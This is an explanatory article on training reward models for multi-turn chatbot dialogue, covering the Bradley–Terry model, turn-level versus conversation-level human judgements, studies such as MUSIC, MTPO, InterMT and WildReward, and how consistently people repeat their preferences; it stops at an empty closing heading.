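# Reward models for multi-turn dialogue when turn-by-turn preference judgements disagree

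## How preference judgements train a reward model, and what several turns add

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a piece of text a single number, intended to reflect how much people like it. Chatbot developers fit reward models to human judgements, usually comparisons between two replies, and then use the scores to train the chatbot. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developed around single replies, where a person writes a prompt, a language model answers, and somebody judges the answer. A conversation has several turns, each consisting of one user message and the model's reply. Judges can assess the replies one at a time (turn-level judgements) or assess whole conversations (conversation-level judgements), and the two often disagree. Researchers have not settled which kind of judgement a reward model should predict, partly because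 much of the theory and evidence comes from single replies.

### From comparisons to scores

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they have the language model produce new replies, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The standard early example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to label data. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for the first step, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for the last step, which needed no human labels.

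Scores for individual replies, such as marks out of five, are hard to keep consistent. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, note that people are better at telling two things apart than at placing one thing on an absolute scale, and their own ratings of single chatbots depended heavily on the day they collected them. Almost everyone therefore trains on comparisons and reduces each one to a winner and a loser, according to Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*. This discards information, such as how strongly a judge preferred one reply. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let workers state the strength of each preference, but then dropped the comparisons at the weakest level and counted all the others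 equally.

The step from votes to scores rests on a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each item has a hidden positive strength $p$, and a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. An item four times as strong as its rival wins 80% of the time. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, $p_i = e^{r_i}$, and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ gives the usual form of the Bradley–Terry model:

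$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i-r_j).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and the difference $r_i-r_j$ is the margin. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a margin of 1 gives 73%, and a margin of 2 gives 88%. The margin is the logarithm of the odds, $\ln\big(P/(1-P)\big)$.

For a language model, the item is a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$, and a neural network with parameters $\theta$ computes the score $r_\theta(x,y)$. The network is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. This method has changed little. For example, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) added such a layer to a language model with 72 billion parameters, trained it on human comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula, and found that one pass through the data worked best.

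Fitting means choosing $\theta$ so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. Probabilities of separate choices multiply, so developers take logarithms and add. For one comparison, with $y_w$ the reply that won and $y_l$ the one that lost, the quantity to minimise is the log loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

The loss is 0.13 when the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the other, 0.69 when the two score the same, and 2.13 when the preferred response scores 2 points lower. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

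Suppose that eight people out of ten prefer the first reply. Because log loss is a proper scoring rule, the average loss over their ten votes is smallest when the predicted probability is 0.8, which means a margin of $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. The margin therefore measures how reliably people choose one reply over the other, but doesn't directly measure how much they care. It can be large for a trivial slip that every judge notices and zero for a serious question that divides them evenly.

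Such disagreements are common. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that people make preference judgements under instructions, within a culture and under time pressure, and that two reasonable annotators may disagree. The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues, whose workers compared replies inside a conversation, found only about 63% agreement between those workers and the company's own researchers. Two people choosing at random between two replies would agree half the time. The two studies used different tasks and people, so the gap between their figures proves little.

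The formula also has a blind spot, and it matters a good deal once conversations come in. Add the same constant $c$ to both scores and nothing changes:

$$\sigma\big((r_i+c)-(r_j+c)\big) = \sigma(r_i-r_j).$$

The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. For any function $b(x)$ of the prompt alone, the scores $r(x,y)$ and $r(x,y)+b(x)$ fit every comparison between two replies to the same prompt equally well. So a reply that scores 5 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a reply that scores 3 on another. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the overall level by convention, shifting the scores so that the answers their contractors had written averaged zero.

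### Training the policy

The language model that developers train on the scores is the policy, written $\pi$. In standard RLHF it receives a prompt, writes one reply, collects one reward, and the episode ends. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's replies. The second is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over replies has moved from that of the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers need the penalty because the reward model is only a proxy for human preferences, and a policy that drifts far from familiar text can find replies that score well but that people dislike.

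This blind spot is harmless when each episode has a single reply. Every reply to prompt $x$ gets the same bonus $b(x)$, so the bonus doesn't change how the replies rank or which policy is best. This argument depends on the prompt being fixed. Lambert's textbook lists this as one of the ways RLHF differs from ordinary reinforcement learning, since prompts come from a dataset and a reply does not influence the next prompt.

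### Replies that change what the user says next

In a conversation, the policy chooses only its own replies, but each reply influences everything that follows. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) treats a dialogue as a chain of states. In the notation used here, the history $h_t$ is everything said up to and including the user's message at turn $t$. The policy writes a reply $y_t$, the user responds, and the next history $h_{t+1}$ consists of $h_t$, $y_t$ and the user's new message.

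When a dialogue has several turns, a score can apply to a reply on its own, to a reply given the conversation so far, or to the whole conversation. The reply "It opens at nine" is clear and polite on its own. It may be poor given the conversation so far, if the user asked about closing time or the model said ten o'clock two turns earlier. A score for the whole conversation would depend on whether the user got what they came for. Some datasets include scores at more than one level. For *InterMT*, a dataset of conversations with text and images, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) asked workers to assess individual turns on four dimensions and then the entire conversation on five others.

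Most multi-turn preference datasets follow only one reply at each turn, so they don't show how the conversation would have gone after a rejected one. In the Anthropic interface, the worker sees two replies at each turn and picks one, and the conversation continues from that reply, which yields about four comparisons per conversation. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar scheme for DeepMind's dialogue model Sparrow, except that a model also wrote the user's messages. In the public dataset PRISM, as *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) describes it, the winning model supplies all the candidates in later turns, so those comparisons are between replies from the same model.

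As a result, what look like pairs of conversations are often pairs of single replies to the same long prompt. *MUSIC* (2025), a paper on reward models for multi-turn dialogue, applies the Bradley–Terry formula to whole conversations and observes that the two conversations in existing datasets often differ only in the final turn. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were somewhat more accurate at the first turn than at later ones, where accuracy was almost constant. This is good evidence that a long history does not by itself make preferences between replies hard to predict. But both candidates in each comparison continued the same conversation, so the finding does not show how well the models would compare conversations that diverged earlier.

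Training on turn-level scores has a matching limit. Each of Sparrow's training episodes is one statement with the preceding dialogue as context, so the reward for a statement leaves out its effect on later ones. Lang and colleagues describe a chatbot that lacks the information to answer well. Asking the user for details may be the best move, but a judge who sees only the chatbot's question, not the user's reply or the improved answer, can hardly tell whether it is. They argue for comparing complete conversations instead.

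To connect the levels, researchers usually add the turn rewards up. The sum is the return, and the Bradley–Terry model then applies to returns:

$$G(C)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(h_t,y_t), \qquad P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(G(A)-G(B)\big).$$

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this formula to train agents for Atari games and simulated robots. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. Under the plain formula, the judge's error rate approaches zero as the margin grows, but people sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is easy, so the researchers assumed a 10% chance that the judge answers at random. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still presents the plain formula as the standard framework.

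Applying the formula to conversations instead of two-second clips relies on two assumptions that may not hold. A plain sum assumes that the judge doesn't care when things happen, which Christiano and colleagues acknowledge and which is easier to accept for a clip than for an hour's discussion. It also assumes that quality adds up across turns, whereas Smith and colleagues hold that a conversation is more than the sum of its parts. Their examples are repetition and contradiction, which only show over several turns. A turn reward that takes the history into account can penalise a reply that repeats or contradicts an earlier one, but it has more trouble with a reply whose fault or merit appears only later.

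The bonus $b(h_t)$ cancels in comparisons between replies to the same history, so those comparisons do not constrain it. It no longer cancels in a sum over turns, because the policy's earlier replies help determine which histories it meets. A policy could therefore raise its return by steering towards histories with a high bonus. Even a constant bonus is a problem when conversations differ in length, because adding $c$ to every turn reward changes the difference between two returns by $c$ times the difference in the number of turns.

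### Two turns won, the conversation lost

An invented example illustrates the conflict. Conversations A and B start from the same user message and have three turns each. Judges compare the replies turn by turn, reading each reply after the conversation that led to it, and ten judges compare the whole conversations.

| What judges compare | Histories | Probability that A wins | Margin in A's favour |
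|---|---|---|---|
| Replies at turn 1 | the same | 0.8 | 1.39 |
| Replies at turn 2 | different | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| Replies at turn 3 | different | 0.1 | −2.20 |
| Whole conversations | – | 0.3 (3 of 10 judges) | −0.85 |

A wins two of the three turns but loses the vote on the whole conversation to B, seven to three. The policy would therefore learn to imitate A if conversations were scored by counting turns won, but B if they were scored by an overall verdict.

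These numbers are consistent with one another. Suppose the user wants a refund for a cancelled flight. A explains the general rules at once, while B asks where the user bought the ticket, and most judges prefer the direct answer. At turn 2 A adds more detail and stays slightly ahead. At turn 3 the general rules turn out not to cover this ticket, and B has the right form ready because it asked. A judge who sees the whole conversation may well think that B's question was the better first move. Counting the turns each side won also ignores the margins, and A loses turn 3 by more than it wins the other two combined. The three margins add up to about −0.4, which gives A a 40% chance of being preferred, so even an unweighted sum favours B, though less clearly than the judges did.

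The overall verdict is a rough measurement. If the two conversations were equally good and each judge chose at random, A would get three votes or fewer about 17% of the time.

The turn-level figures need care for a different reason. At turn 1 both replies answer the same message, but from turn 2 on they answer users who have had different conversations. The 0.1 at turn 3 therefore reflects both the quality of A's reply and the situation that A's earlier replies created. A's reply might be a good one in a conversation that had already gone badly, so the figure does not estimate how it would fare if both models had to answer the same message. A reward model fitted to same-history comparisons can't be relied on to reproduce the figure either, because the difference between its scores for the two replies includes the difference between two history bonuses, which its training data does not determine.

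Real systems also show gaps between the levels. Smith and colleagues compared two versions of a chatbot, only one of which had been trained on dialogue. Workers chose which reply sounded more human at each turn as they chatted. Excluding the opening greeting, the trained version won more of the turns in 93% of conversations. When other people read complete conversations, they picked it only 54% of the time. The same version won both comparisons, so this is milder than the invented case, and the change from taking part to reading may explain some of the gap. But a reward model fitted to the turn-by-turn choices would show a far larger margin than one fitted to the whole-conversation choices.

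Vote counts alone do not show why judgements conflict, and the possible reasons call for different remedies. The same person may judge inconsistently, choosing the other reply when given the same pair a second time. Two careful judges with settled views may want different things from a chatbot. The user's wishes may also change during the conversation. Chen and colleagues describe a user who asks for a picture of a vase and, only after seeing it, wants the vase moved or restyled.

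## Choosing what is judged: one reply, a whole conversation or both

A developer first has to decide what the judges will compare. The cheapest option is two replies to the same history, because the judge reads the conversation once and then two short texts. Comparing two whole conversations takes far longer, and the judge gives only one verdict even though the conversations may differ in dozens of small ways. A developer can also collect both kinds of judgement, or do without hired judges and infer users' opinions from what they type next.

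### Pairs that differ only in the last reply

*MUSIC* starts from Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K, a typical public preference dataset. Most of its pairs have a single turn, and the conversations in longer pairs differ only at the end. To address this, the paper generates artificial pairs that diverge earlier.

The procedure cuts off a conversation from the dataset after a randomly chosen turn and continues it in two branches. In each branch, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, plays both the user and the chatbot for up to five more turns. In the good branch, it answers the simulated user. In the bad branch, a prompt tells it to write a new instruction that is closely related to the user's but different in meaning, and then to answer the new instruction well. Only the answer goes into the conversation. A user who asks for a vegetarian dinner for four might receive an excellent recipe for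 a vegetarian packed lunch. The simulated user reacts separately in each branch, so the two histories diverge. Nobody labels the result, because the good branch is treated as better based on how it was generated.

The researchers trained two reward models from the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with the Bradley–Terry loss. The baseline was trained on about 73,000 original pairs, and the other model on those plus 31,000 generated ones. Each reward model then guided a chatbot through three-turn conversations. At every turn the chatbot wrote two, four or eight candidate replies, and the conversation continued with the one the reward model scored highest. Gemini 1.5 Pro compared the finished conversations, reading each pair in both orders. It preferred the ones guided by the reward model trained on the extra pairs, and that model's lead generally grew with the number of candidates.

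On RewardBench, a benchmark that consists mainly of single-reply comparisons, the extra data raised accuracy from 85.7% to 87.2%. Most of the gain came from reasoning questions (78.6% to 82.5%), although the generated conversations were not designed to help with reasoning. Accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 91.9% to 91.6%.

The generated pairs did little or no harm on single replies and probably helped in conversations. But in the conversational test, the reward model only chose among replies that continued the same conversation, a kind of comparison the original data already covered. It never had to rank two conversations that had diverged, although the new pairs were meant to train it to do that. Gemini also wrote the pairs, played the user and judged the outcome, so its biases may account for part of the improvement.

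The training schedule may also have favoured the new model. Each model trained for 2,500 steps of 64 pairs, or 160,000 pairs in all, so the baseline went through its smaller dataset about 2.2 times and the new model went through its own only about 1.5 times. *MUSIC* recommends fewer than two passes to limit overfitting, so the baseline might have come closer to the new model if its training had stopped earlier.

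The idea still has some merit in principle, because once two branches have diverged, their history bonuses $b(h)$ no longer cancel. Comparing the branches therefore constrains those bonuses, at least for histories that grew from the same opening. How much a reward model learns this way depends on the faults in the bad branches. Here the prompt inserts only one fault, a reply that answers a slightly different question. The bad branches would show a chatbot contradicting itself or forgetting what the user said three turns ago only by accident.

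### Whole conversations

Besides the clarifying question, Lang and colleagues give an example in favour of comparing complete conversations in which a seller opens with too high a price. Judged alone, the opening message looks like a mistake, but it may be the first step towards a good sale.

Some invented numbers for the clarifying question show how much the verdict depends on what comes later. Suppose that answering at once solves the user's problem 40% of the time. If the chatbot asks a question first, 90% of users reply, and with the reply in hand the chatbot succeeds 80% of the time. Asking then leads to success in at least 72% of conversations. Now suppose that the chatbot is bad at using what users tell it and still succeeds only 40% of the time. The identical question has gained nothing and cost the user a message. Reinforcement learning has a standard name for the quantity that the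 judge would have to estimate, the action value:

$$Q^{\pi}(h_t,y_t)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\text{result of the finished conversation}\mid h_t,y_t\big].$$

The superscript $\pi$ indicates that the value of a reply depends on how the policy behaves afterwards. Training changes the policy, so even a judge with perfect foresight would give judgements that go out of date.

#### Preferences without scores

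Lang and colleagues also question the step from preferences to scores. A Bradley–Terry reward model gives every conversation a score, which puts the conversations in order, but majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three judges rank three conversations, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three conversations the same score and predicts 50% for every comparison, although the votes split 67 to 33.

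Their preference model avoids the problem because it never scores a conversation by itself. It takes two finished conversations that started from the same context and outputs the probability that the first one wins. With a circle there is no best conversation to aim for, so the goal becomes a policy that no rival can beat more than half the time:

$$\pi^{*}\in\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

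Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. In the example, a policy that produces A, B and C equally often qualifies, because it wins half its comparisons against any opponent. The training method, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), has the policy compete with itself. The policy generates two conversations, the preference model estimates which would win, and the update makes the replies that led to wins more likely, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The opponent therefore improves along with the policy, whereas a fixed reward model would apply the same standard throughout training.

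#### A teacher and a car dealer

In the Education Dialogue experiment, a teacher explains a topic to a student who likes to learn in a particular way, such as through discussion or hands-on work. The teacher doesn't know which way at the start. Google's Gemini Ultra wrote example conversations, and Lang and colleagues used them to train two small language models, one as the teacher (the policy) and one as the student. Gemini also supplied the preferences, following instructions to look for clear, enthusiastic explanations and students who feel comfortable asking questions.

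The researchers trained some teachers on judgements of single turns and others on judgements of whole conversations. For single turns, the judge saw two possible replies, but not what followed, and picked the one it thought would be better for the conversation as a whole. For whole conversations, it compared complete dialogues, and the researchers used its choices to fit either a Bradley–Terry reward model or the preference model that MTPO needs. Gemini Ultra then compared 1,000 conversations for each pairing of trained teachers. The MTPO figures are for the stronger of two variants, which generates its competing conversations from a blend of the current policy and the starting model.

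| Winner and loser | Win rate, 770 million parameters | Win rate, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation-level reward model over turn-level reward model | 55% | 82% |
| MTPO over turn-level reward model | 72% | 93–95% |
| MTPO over conversation-level reward model | 71% | 86% |

Conversation-level training won at both sizes, but only narrowly for the smaller teacher unless it was combined with MTPO. The last column gives a range because the paper reports two slightly different figures for the same pairing.

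The researchers also tested whether turn-level judges go wrong because they can't see how the conversation continues. They continued the conversation from each of the two candidate replies and had the judge compare the finished versions. A smaller model, Flan-T5 XL, judged the resulting teachers. Those trained with the continuations did no better than those trained without them, winning 48.5% of their comparisons, and they lost to conversation-level training 59% to 41%.

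This counts against the clarifying-question argument as a full explanation. Lang and colleagues suggest two other causes. One is that the estimates become outdated as the policy changes, as the superscript in the formula suggests. The other is the history bonus again: turn-level comparisons, with or without foresight, only compare replies to the same history, so they don't show whether that history was worth reaching. The experiment doesn't separate the two causes, but both are reasons to compare conversations that took different paths.

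In the other experiment, Car Dealer, the policy tries to sell a car for as much as possible, so the sale price provides a true score to check against. The researchers turned pairs of sale prices into preferences with the Bradley–Terry formula. A policy trained directly on the price scored 58.4 on the paper's price measure, and MTPO with access to the true preferences scored 57.1. When the methods had to learn a model from a fixed set of preferences, MTPO scored 58.6 and the Bradley–Terry reward model scored 53.2. The 95% intervals for all four scores were ±0.3 or less.

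Learning from preferences therefore worked almost as well as learning from the price itself. Circular preferences can't explain the 5-point gap between the two learned models, because price ranks all the conversations in a single order. The paper's tentative explanation is that the preference model generalises better. So MTPO's advantage in Education Dialogue is not by itself evidence that judges there had circular preferences.

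Every user and every judge in these experiments was a program, and the policies were small even for 2024. Lang and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. Human judges would also make it much more expensive. An episode in Education Dialogue runs to about ten turns, so a judge comparing two conversations would read about twenty of the teacher's replies to produce one verdict, which would then be the training signal for all of them. Working out which replies deserve the credit is a separate problem, discussed later under dividing a conversation's rating among its turns.

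### Both levels

Chen and colleagues paid 30 full-time workers to judge both single turns and whole conversations. *InterMT* contains 32,459 of these human annotations, on nine dimensions. For each turn, the workers assessed whether the pictures matched the text, how good the pictures and the text each were, and whether the reply fitted the conversation so far. For the whole conversation, they assessed use of context, helpfulness and completeness, recognition of crucial steps, the match between pictures and text throughout, and consistency of style.

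AI agents wrote the conversations. Starting from 15,604 opening questions, they wrote several answers to each question, then several follow-up questions to each answer, and so on, producing a tree of conversations for each opening question. The dataset is unusually useful for comparing the reply level with the conversation level, because paths that split at the last reply give pairs of replies to the same history, while paths that split at the first give pairs of whole conversations.

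Chen and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to each kind of pair. The paired conversations share only the opening question. The researchers tested the models on opening questions held out of training. They found that turn-level modelling captured people's preferences more effectively, and report that direct conversation-level modelling often missed finer preferences, especially in long and complicated exchanges.

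They also tested each model on the other level's judgements. Both kinds of model could predict preferences at the other level, but those trained on whole conversations did so more easily. Their explanation is that judgements of a whole conversation reflect stable, general wishes, while judgements of a turn depend on the moment. In a separate test, training on more of the early turns improved predictions for later ones, though the benefit faded for turns further away. The discussion of judgements that change during a conversation covers how closely the turn ratings track the final rating.

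#### Do the two results conflict?

Chen and colleagues recommend turn-level modelling and Lang and colleagues recommend conversation-level modelling, but the recommendations don't necessarily conflict, because they rest on different measurements. Chen and colleagues measured how well a reward model predicts judgements it hasn't seen, while Lang and colleagues measured the quality of the conversations that the trained policy goes on to have. A reward model can predict very accurately which of two replies people prefer and still be a poor guide for training, as in the refund example. Conversation-level models can be better guides even when their accuracy is lower. Whole conversations are hard to compare, so judgements of them are probably noisier, and noise in the test labels lowers any model's measured accuracy.

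The tasks also favour different levels of judgement. In Education Dialogue, a teacher who asks early on how the student likes to learn may benefit only several turns later. Two of the four turn-level dimensions in *InterMT* concern pictures, and a badly drawn picture is a fault as soon as it appears. Education Dialogue also favoured conversation-level training because the final evaluation used the same kind of judgement that the training had optimised for.

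Chen and colleagues compared language models' ratings with people's and found about 60% agreement on turns and markedly less on whole conversations. When five leading models of early 2025 had to pick the better of two candidates, they matched people 50–54% of the time on the turn-level dimensions and 51–55% on the conversation-level ones, where chance would give 50%. Those models are long out of date and the task involved pictures, so the figures are a poor guide to current judges. But the Gemini models used as judges by Lang and colleagues and in *MUSIC* were older still. The conversation-level results of both studies show that training can improve a language model's ratings of conversations, but people may not rate those conversations the same way.

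So the results don't contradict each other, and the transfer result slightly supports Lang and colleagues. If turn-level comparisons leave the history bonus undetermined, a model trained on them should struggle to rank conversations with different histories. A model trained on whole conversations doesn't have this problem, though it may be less precise about single replies. Chen and colleagues found this asymmetry, although their own explanation would also account for it. Neither group ran a direct test, which would train one policy on human judgements of single turns and another on human judgements of whole conversations, using the same conversations for both, and have people compare the results.

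### The user's next message

Users often react to a reply in their next message. Unlike hired judges, they have the problem they are asking about, and they react after reading the reply and perhaps trying it. These reactions cost nothing to collect, but each concerns a single reply, with no alternative to compare it with, and someone has to interpret it.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, trained a reward model on reactions from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They first had a language model sort 10,000 follow-up messages, of which about 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. The researchers read a sample of 200 themselves and found that about 86% of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous reply, while the rest were related questions.

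To get usable ratings out of this, they defined five levels: explicit rejection, correction of an error, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. The language model assigned a level to each message and chose neutral unless it had strong evidence for another. Two repairs followed:

- If a neutral message closely resembled a positive one within two turns of it, Peng and colleagues counted it as positive too. This added about 12,310 examples and enlarged the positive group by 29%. They had checked the idea on only 20 cases, of which 90% supported it.
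- If a user complained because the chatbot had rightly refused a dangerous request, they corrected the rating. This affected only 572 examples.

They then dropped everything still neutral, which left about 186,000 rated replies.

The second repair had a large effect, although its 572 corrections changed only about 0.3% of the data. Peng and colleagues tested their smaller model on prompts that a chatbot should refuse, and it preferred the refusal 90.4% of the time with the corrections and 28.5% without them. On harmless prompts, where the helpful reply is the right choice, its accuracy was 72.0% with the corrections and 97.0% without them. The corrections thus moved the model from preferring refusals too rarely to preferring them somewhat too often.

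Since each reply has a rating instead of a rival, the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't apply directly. Peng and colleagues numbered the four remaining levels from 1 to 4 and trained the model to predict the probability that the level $\ell$ exceeds 1, 2 and 3. The score is the expected level:

$$r(h,y)=1+\sum_{k=1}^{3}P(\ell>k\mid h,y).$$

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reply scores 2.6. This approach, ordinal regression, uses the order of the levels, but its training loss doesn't assume that the steps between them are equal. It also fixes the overall level of the scores, which comparisons don't determine, because adding 1 to every score would change the predictions and make them worse. On 948 held-out replies from WildChat, the model separated well-received replies from badly received ones better than conventional reward models did. But the same pipeline produced the test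 labels, which gave the new model an advantage.

On benchmarks of mostly single replies, the larger version had mixed results. It scored 86.0% on RewardBench, below the best conventional model's 95.1%. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether attractive style and excessive length sway a model's scores, it led with 69.7% against 62.8%. Peng and colleagues suggest that real users complain about long answers that are wrong. They also found that, for the same amount of data, using ratings from ten times as many users produced a better model.

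#### What users write later in a conversation

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sorted users' messages in WildChat differently. It found that 27% of the messages opened a conversation, 40% made a new request, 27% repeated an earlier request with some feedback, such as "make them creative", and 5% repeated one without feedback. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn, repeated requests with feedback made up 83% of users' messages.

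Conversations in WildChat average about 2.5 turns, and Jin and colleagues explain the shortage of praise by the fact that satisfied users often just leave. Those who remain after the fifth turn are disproportionately people who still want something changed. The mix of messages could therefore shift towards feedback even if no user's standards changed, so the figures don't establish that users grow more critical as they go on.

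When ratings come from follow-up messages, a reply that solves the problem may go unrated because it gets no follow-up, while a reply that nearly solves it gets a correction. If a reward model is trained only on rated replies, its training data will therefore include few of the best ones.

Researchers disagree about what some user messages mean. Jin and colleagues give the example of a user who asks what hoods signify in an invented world and then asks how different social classes see them. They count the second question as a new attempt with feedback, and their method treats the replies before such messages as unsatisfactory. Peng and colleagues treat a relevant follow-up question as a sign of engagement, and therefore as mildly positive. The same message could lower a reply's score in one system and raise it in the other. Users' answers to a chatbot's clarifying questions are also hard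 to interpret. They express neither pleasure nor annoyance, so the cautious sorting rule would probably class the example as neutral and exclude it.

#### Turning complaints into comparisons

A user's complaint can also supply the missing rival reply. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to look for signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction in 148,715 multi-turn WildChat conversations. About 12.8% contained such a signal, with 13,582 conversations showing dissatisfaction and 5,447 showing satisfaction. GPT-4's agreement with human experts was fair to good, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction.

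For each signal, GPT-4 summarised what the user seemed to want. In the main version of the dataset, the reply that had annoyed the user became the loser of a pair, and GPT-4 wrote a winner to fit the summary. The full dataset has 20,281 such examples. The user never saw the winning reply, so each pair combines a real complaint with GPT-4's guess at what would have satisfied the user. When Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 check 500 samples against the users' summarised wishes, it preferred the intended winner in just over 70% of cases. For winners written by smaller models, the share was about half, so the researchers discarded the pairs from those models that failed the check.

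Jin and colleagues build pairs in much the same way, by having the chatbot rewrite its reply in light of the user's message. Ten people compared the resulting chatbot with the original and preferred the new one 72.6% of the time. But the gains depended heavily on filtering the data. The chatbot improved by 23.4 points with filtering on a test based on real users' conversations, and by only 2.5 without it. The filter was an existing reward model, which removed rewrites that scored worse than the original reply, along with pairs that looked unreliable in other ways. Users' messages were thus a useful addition to a conventional reward model, but this experiment gives little reason to think they could replace one.

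Some feedback is also best ignored. Shi and colleagues mention users who ask for unfiltered answers. They added a safety instruction when generating the preferred replies, but admit that it is not foolproof. They also warn that their data over-represents dissatisfied users, who may be a minority.

The table matches each kind of judgement to the purpose for which the evidence supports it best.

| Purpose | Suitable judgements | Main weakness |
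|---|---|---|
| Choosing among candidate replies at a given point | Comparisons of replies to the same history | They don't show which history is better |
| Adding contrast over several turns to an existing dataset at low cost | Generated pairs in the style of *MUSIC* | They cover only the faults that the generator inserts |
| Training for results that appear late, as in teaching or negotiation | Comparisons of whole conversations | Each verdict takes a lot of reading and doesn't identify the turn responsible |
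| Finding out where the levels disagree | Human judgements of both turns and whole conversations | They cost the most to collect |
| Learning what real users want corrected | Users' next messages, after filtering | Satisfied users often leave without a word, and many messages are ambiguous |

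## When the same comparison gets different answers

Suppose again that 80% of judges prefer reply A to reply B. A Bradley–Terry reward model learns a margin of about 1.39 from these votes. At least three very different groups of judges could produce this split, and the model would learn the same margin from each.

| Large group of judges | Votes for A | Same person gives the same answer twice | Two different people agree |
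|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans towards A and picks it 80% of the time | 80% | 68% | 68% |
| 60% always pick A, 40% choose at random | 80% | 80% | 68% |
| 80% always pick A, 20% always pick B | 80% | 100% | 68% |

In the first row, two answers match when both are A (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are B (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), for a total of 68%. The groups differ only in the third column, which a developer can fill in only by asking the same person the same question again. A clearer task or more careful judges might help if 40% of the judges choose at random, but they won't change the result if 20% of people firmly prefer B.

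### Asking the same people again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports how often people made the same choice when they repeated a comparison. Participants compared two replies to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to memories about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 of these comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply 51 times (68.0%). They chose the same reply in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called it much better, and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it only slightly better.

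People are likely to change their answers more often when the two options are close, but a gap of this size could easily arise by chance in such a small sample. The answer scale also had a middle option, "about the same", so some changes may have been moves to that option rather than reversals.

A repeat rate of 68% doesn't mean that a reward model can predict at most 68% of judgements. Suppose that in every comparison the judge picks a favoured reply with probability $q$. The repeat rate is then

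$$q^2+(1-q)^2,$$

which equals 0.68 when $q=0.8$. A model that always named the favoured reply would be right 80% of the time. But the same repeat rate would also arise if judges had firm views on 36% of comparisons and tossed a coin for the other 64%, and then no model could do better than 68%. Ignoring ties, and assuming that people don't remember their first answers, the ceiling lies somewhere between those two figures. For the strong preferences, the same reasoning gives a ceiling between 74% and 85%. The paper's own reward model predicted 72.8% of them, so it may have had little room left to improve.

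Averages over many judgements are much steadier than single judgements. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which studies advertising in chatbot replies, repeatedly split its human judgements into random halves and estimated people's overall preferences from each half. The estimates nearly matched, with a reliability of about 0.97 out of 1. Noisy judgements can therefore be enough to show which of two systems people prefer. Training a reward model is harder because it must learn about individual replies, often from one vote each.

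The closest evidence for whole conversations comes from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study that brought back 530 people two years after they had contributed to the PRISM dataset. Each person talked to four models side by side, then rated the four conversations from 0 to 100 and ranked them. Their top-rated conversation was also their top-ranked one in 68.8% of trials, where chance would give 25%. People answered two different questions in one sitting, so this isn't a true repeat, and it probably overstates how well their choices would hold up a week later.

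The participants' general wishes seemed more stable. When they saw the description of good AI behaviour they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. People easily agree with their own words, but they may well have lasting views about chatbots and still waver over which of two replies fits those views better.

### Accidental repeats in PRISM

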